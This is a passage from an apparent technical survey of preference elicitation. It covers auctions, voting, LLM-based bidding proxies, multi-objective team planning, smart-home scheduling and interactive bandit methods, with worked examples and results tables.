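1. List every possible allocation as a candidate. With *n* bidders and *m* items there are *n*<sup>*m*</sup>.
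2. For each bidder and bundle, record a lower and an upper bound on the bundle's value.
3. Ask a bidder a question and update the bounds. Extra items never make a bundle worse, so an answer about one bundle can also limit the values of larger and smaller ones.
4. Drop every candidate whose total value can't be higher than that of some other remaining candidate.
5. Go back to step 3, unless only one candidate is left or all those left have the same known value.

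A bidder answers a value query by stating what a bundle is worth. An order query is a comparison query about two bundles. Hudson and Sandholm added a third type, in which the bidder thinks a little longer and tightens one of the bounds on a bundle's value. It suits bidders who can estimate a value quickly but need hours to work it out exactly.

Their paper has a small example with two bidders and two items, A and B:

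| | A and B together | A alone | B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Bidder 2 | 9 | 1 | 6 |

The elicitor starts with four candidates and none of these six numbers. One possible series of value queries narrows the candidates' totals as follows:

| Question | Answer | Both to 1 | Both to 2 | A to 1, B to 2 | B to 1, A to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1: A and B? | 8 | 8 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
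| Bidder 2: A and B? | 9 | dropped | 9 | 0 to 17 | 0 to 17 |
| Bidder 2: B? | 6 | | 9 | 6 to 14 | 0 to 17 |
| Bidder 1: A? | 4 | | dropped | 10 | 0 to 17 |
| Bidder 2: A? | 1 | | | 10 | dropped (at most 9) |

The elicitor has now proved that A should go to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2, without asking what B is worth to bidder 1. That value could be as high as 8, but bidder 2 values A so little that swapping the items can't increase the total value. If the last question had instead been about bidder 1's value for B, the swap could still have been worth up to 3 + 9 = 12, and the elicitor would have needed the sixth number as well.

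Other kinds of question can replace the last one. The elicitor can ask each bidder "A or B?" Bidder 1 picks A and bidder 2 picks B, which shows that the swap is no better for either of them. Or bidder 2 can say, after a moment's thought, that A is worth at most 2. That is enough, because the swap's total is then at most 10.

Hudson and Sandholm measured the savings on random values, averaging ten runs for each problem size. They counted an order query as a tenth of a value query. In their model of bound queries, working out both bounds of a bundle exactly costs 2. With two bidders, the average costs of finding the best allocation and proving it best were:

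| Questions used | Items | Average cost | Cost of asking for everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 10 | 361 | 2,046 |
| Value and order | 10 | 324 | 2,046 |
| Bound | 8 | 230 | 1,020 |
| Bound and order | 8 | 172 | 1,020 |

The elicitor needed a smaller share of the preferences as the number of items grew. But the number of bundles doubles with each item, and few people would answer 361 questions about ten items.

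The elicitor chose value queries at random, but only asked a bidder about bundles that they would receive in some remaining candidate. Without that restriction, it asked for nearly all the values. Conen and Sandholm's original rule, which asked about the bundle and bidder that appeared together in the most candidates, needed between half and all of the values, depending on how it broke ties. Hudson and Sandholm concluded that the number of candidates a question affects is a poor guide to which question to ask. They had more success with bound queries, which they chose by estimating how much each answer would tighten the bounds.

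Unless one bidder gets everything, the elicitor has to learn an upper limit on what the whole set of items is worth to each bidder, since any bidder might value it at more than the total value of any other allocation.

*Partial-Revelation VCG Mechanism for Combinatorial Auctions* (Conen and Sandholm, 2002) also studied methods that explore the bidders' combined rankings of bundles. One of them produces, as a by-product, the payments used to encourage honest answers. Hudson and Sandholm tested a method of this kind, which asks for each bidder's favourite bundle, then the second favourite and so on, and found that its advantage shrank as they added bidders. They also thought the questions unrealistic, because a bidder would probably have to sort every bundle to answer them.

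Smith, Sandholm and Simmons (2002), in *Constructing and Clearing Combinatorial Auctions Using Preference Elicitation*, used elicitation in a market where robots bid for exploration work. Elicitation greatly reduced the number of bids that had to be evaluated, and the proportion evaluated fell further on larger problems.

### When every value matters

Random values seldom produce close contests, but in the worst case the elicitor can save very little. Nisan and Segal (2006) proved in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that any method that always finds an efficient allocation between two bidders must sometimes communicate at least as much as one bidder's full list of 2<sup>*m*</sup> − 1 values, even if everybody answers honestly.

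The hard case is a pair of bidders whose preferences exactly offset each other. If *v* is bidder 1's value function and *M* is the set of all the items, give bidder 2 the values

$$\tilde v(S) = v(M) - v(M \setminus S)$$

for each bundle *S*. With bidder 1's values from the example, bidder 2 would value A at 8 − 3 = 5, B at 8 − 4 = 4 and the pair at 8. Every allocation is then worth 8 in total. If A were worth 4.1 to bidder 1 instead of 4, giving A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2 would be the only efficient choice. If it were worth 3.9, that choice would be a mistake. The same is true of every other bundle, so the auctioneer can't safely skip any of them.

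Each possible value function for bidder 1, paired with the bidder 2 who offsets it, must lead to a different sequence of questions and answers. Suppose instead that two different value functions, *v* and *w*, lead to the same sequence. Each bidder answers from their own preferences alone, so the sequence would also be the same if *v* were paired with the opponent of *w*, or *w* with the opponent of *v*. The auctioneer's choice must therefore be efficient in these mixed pairs too. If it gives bidder 1 the bundle *T*, efficiency in the first mixed pair requires *v*(*T*) − *w*(*T*) to be at least as large as *v*(*S*) − *w*(*S*) for every bundle *S*. Efficiency in the second requires it to be at least as small. So *v* and *w* differ by the same amount on every bundle. Both give zero to the empty bundle, so they are the same function, which contradicts the assumption that they are different.

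Nisan and Segal derive the result from a more general one. They show that any method that finds an efficient allocation must also reveal prices that support it, meaning prices at which no bidder would rather have a different bundle. There can be so many of these prices because they can differ between bidders and a bundle's price need not be the sum of its items' prices.

Accepting an imperfect allocation doesn't help much. With two bidders, selling all the items as one lot to the higher bidder always achieves at least half of the maximum total value. Guaranteeing more than half requires communicating a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of items and exceeds 155 million for thirty items.

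It helps much more to know something about the bidders' preferences in advance:

| What the auctioneer knows | To find the best allocation | To get close |
|---|---|---|
| Extra items never make a bundle worse | At least 2<sup>*m*</sup> − 1 numbers | Exponential for a guarantee above half, with two bidders |
| An item also adds less value the more a bidder already has | Still exponential | About *n* × *m* numbers guarantee half |
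| The items are substitutes: a higher price for one never reduces demand for another | One price per item is enough to prove it | Manageable, even for very high accuracy |
| The items are identical | At least *m* numbers | Bits grow only with the logarithm of *m* |

The second row may be surprising, since diminishing returns sound like a strong assumption. To get the half guarantee, the auctioneer goes through the items in a fixed order and gives each one to whoever gains most from adding it to what they already have.

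### Votes

Most votes don't involve money, so the rule for combining preferences uses rankings. Under the Borda rule with ten options, a voter's favourite gets nine points, the next one eight, and so on down to zero. While the ballots are incomplete, an option is a possible winner if some way of filling in the rest would make it win, and a necessary winner if every way would. Once there is a necessary winner, there is no need to ask more questions. Before that, there may be many possible winners, and these definitions don't help to choose among them.

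*Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols* (Lu and Boutilier, 2011) proposed choosing the option with the smallest max regret, which is the most points by which an option could fall short of the winner. The chosen option can be one that is certain to lose the completed vote. In the smallest version of the paper's example, five voters each give one point to each of their two favourites among options *a* to *e*. One voter has chosen *a* and *b*, and another *b* and *c*. The other three will each put either *a* or *c* first, and none of them has *b* in their top two. So *b* will finish with exactly two points, and either *a* or *c* will have at least three. But the winner can't have more than four, so choosing *b* loses at most two points. Choosing *a* could lose three, if *c* gets four points and *a* only one, and the same is true of *c* if the scores are reversed.

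Under the Borda rule, max regret is quick to compute because the computer can treat each ballot separately. To compare a proposed winner with a rival, it completes each ballot in the way that favours the rival most. For example, if a voter hasn't yet compared the two, the computer ranks the rival higher, with as many other options as possible in between. It then adds up the differences in points across the ballots.

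The computer chooses the next question by the current solution rule, as Boutilier and colleagues had done for a single user, but it must also choose which voter to ask. It picks the voter and the comparison that could most reduce the gap between the proposed winner and its most dangerous rival.

Lu and Boutilier tested it on rankings that people had already given, using them to simulate answers. One set came from a survey about sushi and the other from the 2002 Irish election in Dublin North. The table shows how many comparisons each voter made, on average, before the computer could prove who had won under the Borda rule:

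| | Sushi | Dublin North |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | 5,000 | 3,662 |
| Options | 10 | 12 |
| Comparisons chosen by regret | 11.82 | 18.57 |
| Random comparisons | 20.63 | 31.22 |
| Comparisons needed for a full ranking | 25 | 33 |

Proving the winner took about 47% of the comparisons needed for full rankings in one case and 56% in the other. An approximate answer took far fewer. In Dublin North, max regret fell to 18% of its starting level after about six comparisons per voter, compared with 24 when the questions were chosen at random. When voters named their favourites in order, they had to name only 3.4 of the ten kinds of sushi, or 5.5 of the twelve candidates.

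Lu and Boutilier point out that worst-case proofs are as discouraging for voting as for auctions, since the Borda rule can require nearly complete rankings. Real opinions follow more of a pattern than those worst cases do. On artificial ballots, the method needed more questions when the voters' rankings were less alike.

The Dublin figures come from only the 8% of nearly 44,000 voters who ranked all twelve candidates, and these voters may not be typical. The method also asks one question at a time, and each question depends on all the previous answers. A real vote of that size would need about 68,000 questions in sequence, with voters waiting their turn. The method seems better suited to a committee or to software agents than to an election. *Preference Elicitation and Robust Winner Determination for Single- and Multi-winner Social Choice* (Lu, 2020) later extended the approach to votes that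 choose several winners.

### Auctions guided by machine learning

The elicitor's list of candidate allocations soon becomes too long to store. There are about 95 trillion ways to allocate twenty items among five bidders. The combinatorial clock auction, which governments have used widely to sell radio spectrum, avoids storing this list by asking about bundles at given prices. The auctioneer announces a price for each item and asks every bidder which bundle they want at those prices (a demand query). The auctioneer then raises the prices of items that too many bidders want, and asks again. A large auction can take over 100 rounds.

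Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues (2024), in *Prices, Bids, Values*, use neural networks to choose the questions. Their auction starts with 40 demand queries. The first few follow the usual rule for raising prices. After that, the computer trains a network on each bidder's answers so far to predict how much that bidder values any bundle, and picks the prices most likely to match demand to supply. If the bidders' choices at some prices use up every item exactly, the allocation must be efficient, so the auction ends. Otherwise the computer switches to value queries. It finds the allocation that would be best if the networks were right, asks each bidder to value their bundle in that allocation, and retrains the networks.

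The order of the questions matters. At the start, the computer does not know which bundles a bidder cares about, so a value query is likely to concern one that the bidder would never buy. The answer to a demand query identifies an attractive bundle, but it reveals only that the bundle is worth at least its price. Soumalias and colleagues prove that in some auctions no number of demand queries alone can achieve much more than half of the maximum total value. When they asked value queries before demand queries instead of after them, the auction lost up to 5 percentage points more of that maximum.

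The experiments compared the designs on simulated bidders, with 100 questions each. In the most realistic simulation, modelled on Canada's 2014 spectrum auction, the mixed design lost 4.8% of the maximum total value, compared with 6.9% for the best design that used only demand queries, 7.8% for the best that used only value queries and 7.5% for the ordinary clock auction. The real auction raised 5.27 billion dollars, so a difference of two percentage points could be worth over 100 million. In another simulation the losses were, in the same order, 0.04%, 8.4%, 0.4% and 17.4%.

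Asking value queries after demand queries can make the auction's result worse. After the demand queries, the auctioneer has only lower limits on what bundles are worth, so one exact, high value can make a worse allocation look better than the current one. In the Canadian simulation, switching to value queries reduced the result by 7.3 percentage points, and it took 20 more questions to recover. Soumalias and colleagues avoid this by first asking all the bidders to value the bundles they would currently receive.

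Unlike the elicitor, these networks can't rule out an allocation with certainty. They make large auctions practical by not requiring proof that the chosen allocation is the best one, although the prices sometimes provide it.

### Language models that answer for the bidder

Even a hundred well-chosen questions are a lot for a person to answer. A language model might answer most of them for the person after reading a short description of what the person wants.

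Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, tested this in an auction where every bidder has a proxy, a program that bids for them. In each round the auctioneer proposes an allocation with prices, and the proxies of dissatisfied bidders revise their bids. A conventional proxy asks its bidder which bundle they would prefer at those prices. It then removes items from that bundle one at a time, asking for the value each time, until it finds the items that matter.

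They compared this with three proxies that use a language model. The first lets the model choose the questions but bids only on bundles that the bidder has valued. The second also has the model estimate the value of every other bundle from the conversation so far. The third adds an open question in ordinary language at the start. The conventional proxy needed ten interactions with each bidder to reach 75% of the maximum total value, and the three new ones needed about ten, four and two. The reduction therefore came from estimating values that the bidder had not been asked for, and hardly at all from choosing better questions.

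Estimates that are too high can leave a bidder paying more than a bundle is worth, so the proxy multiplies them by 0.75 before bidding. A hybrid version uses the language model for ten rounds, then switches to the conventional questions and gradually shrinks the estimates towards zero. The hybrid eventually found the best allocation, but took about ten more interactions than the conventional proxy to learn a bidder's values exactly.

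Huang and colleagues' test was small, with nine auctions of six items and three simulated bidders each. The same model, GPT-4o mini, played both the proxies and the bidders, so the proxies' guesses about what people want may have been unusually good. It is somewhat reassuring that a different model gave the simulated bidders broadly similar values. The proxy also has to estimate the value of every bundle separately. Although the bidder is spared this work, the computation still grows exponentially, from 64 estimates with six items to over a million with twenty.

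*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to university courses. A student fills in the usual form and adds a paragraph about their preferences. A language model then answers roughly 300 comparison queries for the student, and the answers train a neural network that predicts how much the student would value each possible timetable. For simulated students, the resulting timetable was worth 19.3% more on average than one based on the form alone. Twenty comparisons answered by the students themselves raised the value by 14.2%.

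The model, a small version of Llama 3.1, gave the right answer only 72% of the time. When it answered without reasoning step by step, its accuracy fell to 60% and the improvement was no longer statistically significant. Soumalias and colleagues then replaced the model with simulated answers that were wrong at random:

| Correct answers | Value compared with the form alone |
|---|---|
| 70% | +26.5% |
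| 65% | +18.0% |
| 60% | +4.3% |
| 55% | −14.2% |

Their training method comes with a proof that the student's true preferences fit the noisy answers best whenever more than half are correct. In practice, a proxy that was right 55% of the time did more harm than good, presumably because a few hundred answers are too few for the errors to cancel out. A language model's errors may also be more harmful than random ones. The language model was right slightly more often than the simulated proxy in the top row, yet it achieved a smaller gain. The margins of error overlap, but a smaller gain is what one would expect if the model repeats the same mistakes. For example, Soumalias and colleagues found it weak on comparisons that depend on numerical trade-offs, and asking it more of these would not average the error away. They briefly tried a stronger model, which was right over 80% of the time, but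 stopped because of the cost.

Their experiment also gave every course unlimited places, so no student's timetable depended on anybody else's. It shows that a proxy can describe one person's preferences fairly well, but it doesn't test whether some students' answers could make it unnecessary to ask others.

A proxy can bid badly even when it knows exactly what its user wants. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) told language models what an item was worth to them, between 0 and 49, and entered them in auctions where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy in these auctions is to bid the item's true value. Four models bid too low, by an average of 0.5 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 5.3 for Gemma 3. When the price rose in steps and the models only had to say whether to stay in, Gemma's average error fell to 0.3. Prompting the models to think about their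 opponents' beliefs tended to make their decisions worse. Zhu and colleagues chose models that still made mistakes. More capable models were already close to bidding correctly, but better bidding doesn't help if the proxy has misunderstood what its user wants.

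## Pruning joint plans in cooperative teams (2013 to 2021)

A cooperative team has one utility function, as the two commuters did when a single employer paid for both, so it doesn't need an auction or a vote. The number of joint plans is still a problem. Planners reduce it by using the fact that most agents directly affect only a few others. On a wind farm, for example, a turbine mainly slows the wind for the turbines just behind it.

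A multi-objective coordination graph describes such a team when it makes a single joint decision. Each agent picks an action, and the team's value vector is a sum of terms that each depend on a few agents:

$$\mathbf{V}(a_1,\dots,a_n) = \sum_{e} \mathbf{V}^{e}(\mathbf{a}_e)$$

Here *e* is a small group of agents and **a**<sub>e</sub> is their joint action. Rădulescu and colleagues count this model among the most studied in the field. Teams that learn by trial and error can use the same structure.

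Even a graph with a short description can have a very large Pareto front. Suppose ten pairs of delivery robots carry loads of different sizes. If both robots in the first pair take the fast route, the team saves 1 minute; otherwise it saves 1 unit of energy. These savings double with each pair, reaching 512 minutes or 512 units for the tenth. Minutes and units always add up to 1,023, and every split from (0, 1,023) to (1,023, 0) is possible. No split beats another on both objectives, so the Pareto front has 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 value vectors. An eleventh pair that saved 1,024 minutes or units would double that number. If all the loads were the same size, ten pairs would produce only 11 vectors. In either case, a convex coverage set needs only two plans, all fast and all slow.

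### Using stated trade-offs to drop more plans

A user who can't give exact weights may still be able to state a few trade-offs. Marinescu, Razak and Wilson (2013), in *Multi-objective Constraint Optimization with Tradeoffs*, add such statements to the test for whether one plan dominates another. They write about variables rather than agents, but if each variable is one agent's action, the problem is a coordination graph. Their example has five variables with two values each, and eight of the 32 joint plans are on the Pareto front.

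Suppose the user prefers (0, 1) to (1, 0), so a unit of the second objective is worth more than a unit of the first. Marinescu and colleagues assume that a preference still holds after adding the same vector to both sides, or multiplying both by the same positive number. Adding (8, 20) to both sides shows that (8, 21) is better than (9, 20), which is better than (9, 19). So (8, 21) now dominates (9, 19), even though it is worse on the first objective.

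There is a quicker way to run this test. The user's statement means that the weight *w* on the first objective is at most 0.5. As with the spanning trees earlier, the computer only has to compare plans at the corners of the region of possible weights, here *w* = 0 and *w* = 0.5. At *w* = 0 only the second objective counts, and at *w* = 0.5 only the total of the two matters:

| Value vector | Second objective | Total | Result |
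|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 24) | 24 | 27 | kept |
| (8, 21) | 21 | 29 | kept |
| (9, 19) | 19 | 28 | dropped |
| (10, 16) | 16 | 26 | dropped |
| (11, 14) | 14 | 25 | dropped |
| (12, 12) | 12 | 24 | dropped |
| (13, 8) | 8 | 21 | dropped |
| (14, 6) | 6 | 20 | dropped |

In one case, a single preference statement cut eight plans to two. With more objectives, the computer works out the corners once and reuses them for each comparison, which in some tests was almost ten times as fast as solving a linear program every time.

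The larger saving comes from dropping plans before they are complete. Branch-and-bound search builds a plan one choice at a time. For each partial plan, it computes a bound set, which is a list of optimistic value vectors. Every way of completing the plan is no better than at least one vector in the list. The search abandons the partial plan if the complete plans found so far dominate every vector in the list. Suppose the search has already found a complete plan with value (8, 21), and a partial plan has the single bound (12, 16). The Pareto test alone cannot rule out the partial plan, because 12 is more than 8. The user's statement allows the search to drop it, because (8, 21) is higher on both the second objective (21 to 16) and the total (29 to 28).

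Bound sets can grow to thousands of vectors, so Marinescu and colleagues merge vectors to shrink them. Taking the higher number on each objective merges (21, 3) and (3, 15) into (21, 15), which is too high for (8, 21) to dominate. Given the user's statement, (9, 15) is also at least as good as both original vectors, and (8, 21) dominates it. This tighter bound takes longer to compute, and it was usually worthwhile only when the whole set had to shrink to one vector.

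One set of tests required choosing points in a network so that every link touches at least one of them. With 110 variables, five objectives and no stated trade-offs, the previous algorithm solved one of ten problems within 20 minutes. Merging each bound set into one vector made it possible to solve all ten, in 270 seconds on average. With five trade-offs between pairs of objectives and two among three objectives, problems with 160 variables took 166 seconds when each bound set could keep two vectors. Limiting each set to one vector raised the time to 972 seconds, because the bound was then too loose to rule out much. The computer generated these trade-offs at random, so the tests show how much time such trade-offs can save but not whether people can supply them.

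The method needs linear utility. Marinescu and colleagues prove that their two assumptions lead to exactly the same conclusions as assuming that the user has a weighted sum in mind. The earlier user who judges each plan by its weaker objective prefers (5, 5) to (6, 4). The computer treats this answer as a preference for (0, 1) over (1, 0), because the difference between the two plans is the same in both pairs. Although the user answered correctly, the computer then drops (12, 12), which this user scores at 12, and keeps only (3, 24) and (8, 21), which score 3 and 8.

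If utility is linear, the computer can drop even more plans. Before the user states any trade-off, it can drop three of the eight, (10, 16), (11, 14) and (13, 8), because, like the minibus, they are not the best for any weights. *Computing possibly optimal solutions for multi-objective constraint optimisation with tradeoffs* (Wilson, Razak and Marinescu, 2015) presents a branch-and-bound search that returns only plans that are optimal in at least one scenario the trade-offs allow. Regan and Boutilier's non-dominated policies had to pass the same kind of test.

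### Asking when the list gets too long

Both methods take the preferences as an input. Marinescu and colleagues suggest that they could come from a brief round of questions, but the search itself includes no further questions, even if it finds thousands of plans that one more answer would narrow down.

Lust's *Interactive Pareto local search with imprecise trade-offs* uses the same dominance test but asks the questions during the search. The user sets a maximum number of plans. Whenever the search holds more, the computer asks the user to compare two plans that are nearly equal on all but two objectives, so the user mostly has one trade-off to think about. The computer uses the answer to strengthen the dominance test, drops the plans that fail it, and continues the search.

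Lust tested this on tours of cities with three to six objectives. With 20 cities and five objectives, a search without questions took 35 minutes and found more than 690,000 undominated tours. A search with six questions took 0.27 seconds and found the same tour as filtering the long search's results by the same answers. No test needed more than 17 questions.

On tours of 200 cities, the search with questions was only 1.3 to 23 times as fast, though Lust stopped the other search once it had 500,000 tours. This kind of search makes new tours by altering the ones it has kept, so dropping plans early leaves it fewer to alter, and in a few tests it probably stopped too soon. The only user was simulated and chose between the two tours at random, so the tests give little evidence about real answers.

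### When the costs themselves are unknown

In the methods so far, the computer had every plan's value vector and lacked only the weights. In a distributed constraint optimisation problem (DCOP), the agents share a single objective, minimising the sum of many small cost tables. Each agent controls some of the choices, sees only the tables that involve it, and exchanges messages with the others. If the tables describe people's preferences, some entries may be missing.

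*Preference Elicitation for DCOPs* (Tabakhi, Le and colleagues, 2017) studies a neighbourhood of smart homes, each with an agent that decides when to run appliances such as the dishwasher and the car charger. Electricity prices vary during the day, and the supplier limits the homes' combined use at any time. The agents know the prices and what each appliance consumes, but not how much running an appliance at a given time would inconvenience the household. For ten homes with ten appliances each and six four-hour periods, there are 600 unknown numbers if every home has one user.

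The agents minimise total spending plus total discomfort, weighted equally. Adding up discomfort across homes treats them as a team, even though they belong to different people. One household may have to run its dryer at a bad time because that suits the others.

The computer asks each home to fill in a fixed number of tables before scheduling starts. It estimates the rest from past behaviour or similar users, and each estimate has a mean and a spread. Tabakhi and colleagues compare two main rules for choosing which tables to ask about. The first is based on the probability that the computer would pick the wrong option without asking. If the estimated discomfort is 20 in the morning and 40 in the evening, each with a standard deviation of 10, the morning is better with a probability of 92%, so the risk of a mistake is 8%. They call this risk "regret", although max regret measures a loss of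 utility, not a probability. The second rule selects the table whose apparently best entry has the largest spread.

For a table that links two choices, the first rule favours cases where one choice has a high risk and the other a low one. Tabakhi and colleagues reason that an answer won't change the choices if both are nearly certain, and won't settle much if both are close. The second claim is doubtful, since an answer is often most useful when the decision is close. However, they report that adding the two risks together worked less well.

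In the smart-home tests, the rule based on risk reduced the error by about 30% compared with asking about random tables. On random networks, where more of the choices depended on one another, it reduced the error by about 11%. The rule based on spread was slightly better with one user per home, but with two it was no better than random. All the users were simulated, and their discomfort tended to rise with the price of electricity. An ordinary central solver did all the scheduling, so the experiments didn't test how agents would ask and plan while keeping their users' answers private.

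### Bother costs

Asking for a fixed number of tables treats every question as equally annoying. Le, Tabakhi and colleagues (2018), in *Preference Elicitation with Interdependency and User Bother Cost*, give each question its own cost and the user a total budget. Their model, which they take from earlier work by Fleming, depends on the user's willingness to answer, *w*, from 0 to 10. (This *w* is not a weight on an objective.) If the costs of the questions so far add up to *b*, with older questions counting for less, the total bother is

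$$B = (10 - w) + \frac{\alpha^{b} - 1}{\alpha - 1}, \qquad \alpha = 1.26 - 0.05\,w$$

For an unwilling user, each question is more annoying than the one before:

| User | Bother at *b* = 10 | Bother at *b* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling (*w* = 0) | 45 | 397 |
| Moderate (*w* = 5) | 15 | 27 |
| Willing (*w* = 10) | 3.9 | 4.1 |

The last row is hard to believe because it implies that a willing user would hardly notice ten more questions. *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation* (Zhao et al., 2018) used experiments with online workers to estimate the burden of answering different types of question.

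Le and colleagues also ask fewer questions by guessing some of the preferences. They arrange the preferences in a grid of 55 appliances by 24 hours and assume that many rows resemble one another, as they would for two lights in the same room. After asking some questions, the computer fills in the remaining cells with a standard grid-completion method. It gives priority to questions about rows and columns with few answers so far. Choosing the questions one at a time gave consistently smaller errors on random grids than choosing them all at once, and the results were broadly similar on data from a real house.

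Even the one-at-a-time version doesn't adapt to the user's answers. It chooses questions based on which cells are full, so the computer could write the whole questionnaire in advance. The house data also record when people switched nine appliances on and off, which may differ from when they would have liked to. Le and colleagues measured only how well the computer filled the grid and left the effect on schedules for later work. In *To ask or not to ask*, Gucsi, Tarapore and colleagues later applied a similar method to a simulated office robot with a limit on how much it may annoy people.

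### Questions inside the search

The first searches that paused to ask for missing preferences had a single planner. *Elicitation strategies for fuzzy constraint problems with missing preferences* (2009) compares 16 ways of combining branch-and-bound with questions and finds that the choice of questions is crucial. It also measures the user's effort separately from the number of answers, because a user who names the worst of several missing values gives only one value but has to think about all of them.

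Xiao, Tabakhi and Yeoh (2020), in *Embedding Preference Elicitation Within the Search for DCOP Solutions*, extend asking during the search to teams. They object that the 2017 method asks all its questions before it starts solving, so the questions can't depend on what the search finds. In their version, the agents take turns adding their choices to a partial plan. When the next cost is unknown, the agent first assumes the lowest possible value. For example, the best complete plan so far might cost 30, and the unknown cost might be at least 2. If the known part of the new plan costs 28, the new plan can't be an improvement, so the agent drops it without asking. If the known part costs 26, the total could be as low as 28, so the agent has to ask.

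Xiao and colleagues tested this on random networks, once with free questions and once with questions that cost between 0 and 20 each. In the second case, the search minimised the cost of the plan and the cost of the questions together, with equal weight:

| | 10 agents, free | 10 agents, costly | 20 agents, free | 20 agents, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown costs | 43 | 43 | 182 | 182 |
| Questions asked | 41 | 18 | 177 | 71 |
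| Cost of the plan | 52 | 60 | 232 | 259 |
| Running time (seconds) | 0.5 | 0.03 | 1,230 | 0.16 |

With free questions and 20 agents, the search asked for 97% of the missing costs. Asking during the search therefore saved almost nothing by itself, probably because an assumed minimum of 2 is a weak bound when the true costs are between 2 and 5. The savings came from accepting a plan about 12% more expensive. The questions the search did ask cost about 10 each, the average for all questions, so it doesn't seem to have favored the cheap ones.

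Tabakhi, Yeoh and Yokoo (2019) had already given a single planner three adjustable rules for trading plan quality for fewer questions, with guarantees on quality when asking carries no penalty. Tabakhi (2021), in *Preference Elicitation in Constraint-Based Models*, extended this work to local search, which improves a complete plan through small changes and can handle larger problems. For teams, however, the evidence for asking during the search remained weak, because Xiao and colleagues didn't compare their method with one that asks all its questions first.

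## Learning the environment and the user's utility together (2017 to 2025)

The planners described so far either knew how each plan would do on each objective or could ask people for the missing numbers. Often the numbers can only come from experience. An ambulance service deciding where to station its vehicles doesn't know how an arrangement will affect response times, fuel costs and drivers' stress until it has tried it for a while. In such cases, each value vector is an estimate, and the planner may ask its user to compare two plans that later prove worse than they looked.

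Take the three plans from the section on a single decision maker again, A = (10, 0), B = (6, 6) and C = (0, 10), and suppose that a few lucky trials make A look like (13, 1). A user with *w* = 0.55 prefers (13, 1) to (6, 6), although B is really the best plan for this user. The answer is correct, and it shows that

$$7w - 5(1-w) \ge 0, \quad \text{so} \quad w \ge 5/12 \approx 0.42$$

Recording the answer as "prefers A to B" would imply, with A's real values, that *w* ≥ 0.6, which is false. A planner that is still learning should therefore store the numbers the user saw, not the names of the plans. Even then, the answer is less informative than it seemed, because either A or B could still be the best plan.

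### Bandits and Thompson sampling

The simplest model of this problem is the multi-objective bandit. A bandit (the name comes from slot machines) is a set of options with unknown average results. The planner tries one option, sees a result that depends partly on chance, and chooses again. In the multi-objective version, each result is a vector. The results count from the start, as they do for ambulances that are already on the road, so the usual measure of performance is the total utility lost along the way:

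$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\,u(\boldsymbol{\mu}^{*}) - u(\boldsymbol{\mu}_{a(t)})\,\right]$$

Here *a*(*t*) is the option tried at step *t*, **μ**<sub>a(t)</sub> is its true average vector, and **μ**\* is the average vector of the user's best option. This regret is a running total of actual losses, whereas max regret is a worst case. The total grows more and more slowly if the planner learns, but in proportion to the number of trials if it never does.

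Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, keeps testing uncertain options without wasting too many trials on them. The planner keeps a probability distribution for each option's average result. At each step it draws one number from each distribution, tries the option with the highest draw and updates that option's distribution. Suppose the planner estimates one option's average at 5 and another's at 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. The second option gets the higher draw 24% of the time, so the planner keeps testing it. Once both standard deviations have shrunk to 0.25, this falls to about 0.2%.

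Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits with Gaussian Process Utility Models*, build on Interactive Thompson Sampling (ITS), a method three of them published in 2017. ITS treats the user's weights as one more unknown. At each step it draws a full set of value vectors and a set of weights, finds the best option, then repeats this with fresh draws. If the two options differ, the user compares them. As the planner learns, the two options match more often, so the questions become rarer without a preset limit. In tests, the regret of ITS came close to that of ordinary Thompson sampling with the user's true weights.

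A companion method that used a single best estimate of the weights did worse. Careless fitting of that estimate could put nearly all the weight on one objective after a few answers and stop the method from asking any more questions.

### GUTS, step by step

ITS assumes linear utility. It also questions the user when the two draws disagree only because an option's results are still uncertain. The user's answer can't reduce that uncertainty, so the planner needs more trials.

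Roijers and colleagues address both problems with Gaussian-process Utility Thompson Sampling (GUTS). A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. For every value vector it gives a best guess of the utility and a margin of uncertainty, and it assumes that similar vectors have similar utilities, so each answer is also evidence about nearby vectors. Nobody has to choose a formula for the utility function in advance. Each step goes as follows:

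1. Draw a value vector for every option from the distribution that fits its results so far.
2. Remove every option whose drawn vector is not on the Pareto front.
3. Draw two utility functions that fit the user's answers so far, and find the option that each function ranks highest.
4. If these are different options, ask the user to compare their drawn vectors. Skip the question if the two options' results aren't yet clearly distinct, or if the last question was too recent.
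5. Try the option that the first utility function ranked highest, and record the result.

For example, suppose the drawn vectors are (11, 1), (6, 5) and (5, 4). The vector (5, 4) is discarded because (6, 5) is better on both objectives. One drawn utility function might be roughly linear with *w* = 0.7, which gives 8 for (11, 1) and 5.7 for (6, 5). The other might score a plan by its weaker objective, which gives 1 for (11, 1) and 5 for (6, 5). The functions rank the two plans differently, so a candidate question is whether the user prefers (11, 1) or (6, 5), and either answer makes one kind of function less likely.

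Step 2 exists because a Gaussian process can't strictly enforce the rule that more is never worse. An option dropped at this step can return later, since GUTS draws new vectors the next time.

GUTS uses Hotelling's test, which extends the t-test to vectors, to decide whether two options are distinct. The options pass if a difference as large as the one observed would occur less than 1% of the time by chance when their true averages were equal. This holds back questions at the start, when the planner has little data. But the test doesn't measure whether the difference matters to the user, so even a trivial difference will pass after enough trials.

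Step 3 applies both utility functions to the same set of drawn vectors, so their results can differ only because the functions represent different preferences for the user. An earlier workshop version, *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits for Any Utility Function* by Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues, drew two sets of vectors, as ITS does. When they compared the two approaches in the later paper, drawing one set instead of two left the regret unchanged and clearly reduced the number of questions.

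The user compares randomly drawn vectors rather than the planner's best estimates. This doesn't harm what the planner learns about utility, for the same reason that the answer about (13, 1) was still useful. But the user might wonder why the same ambulance plan has different figures each time.

### How much utility the questions cost

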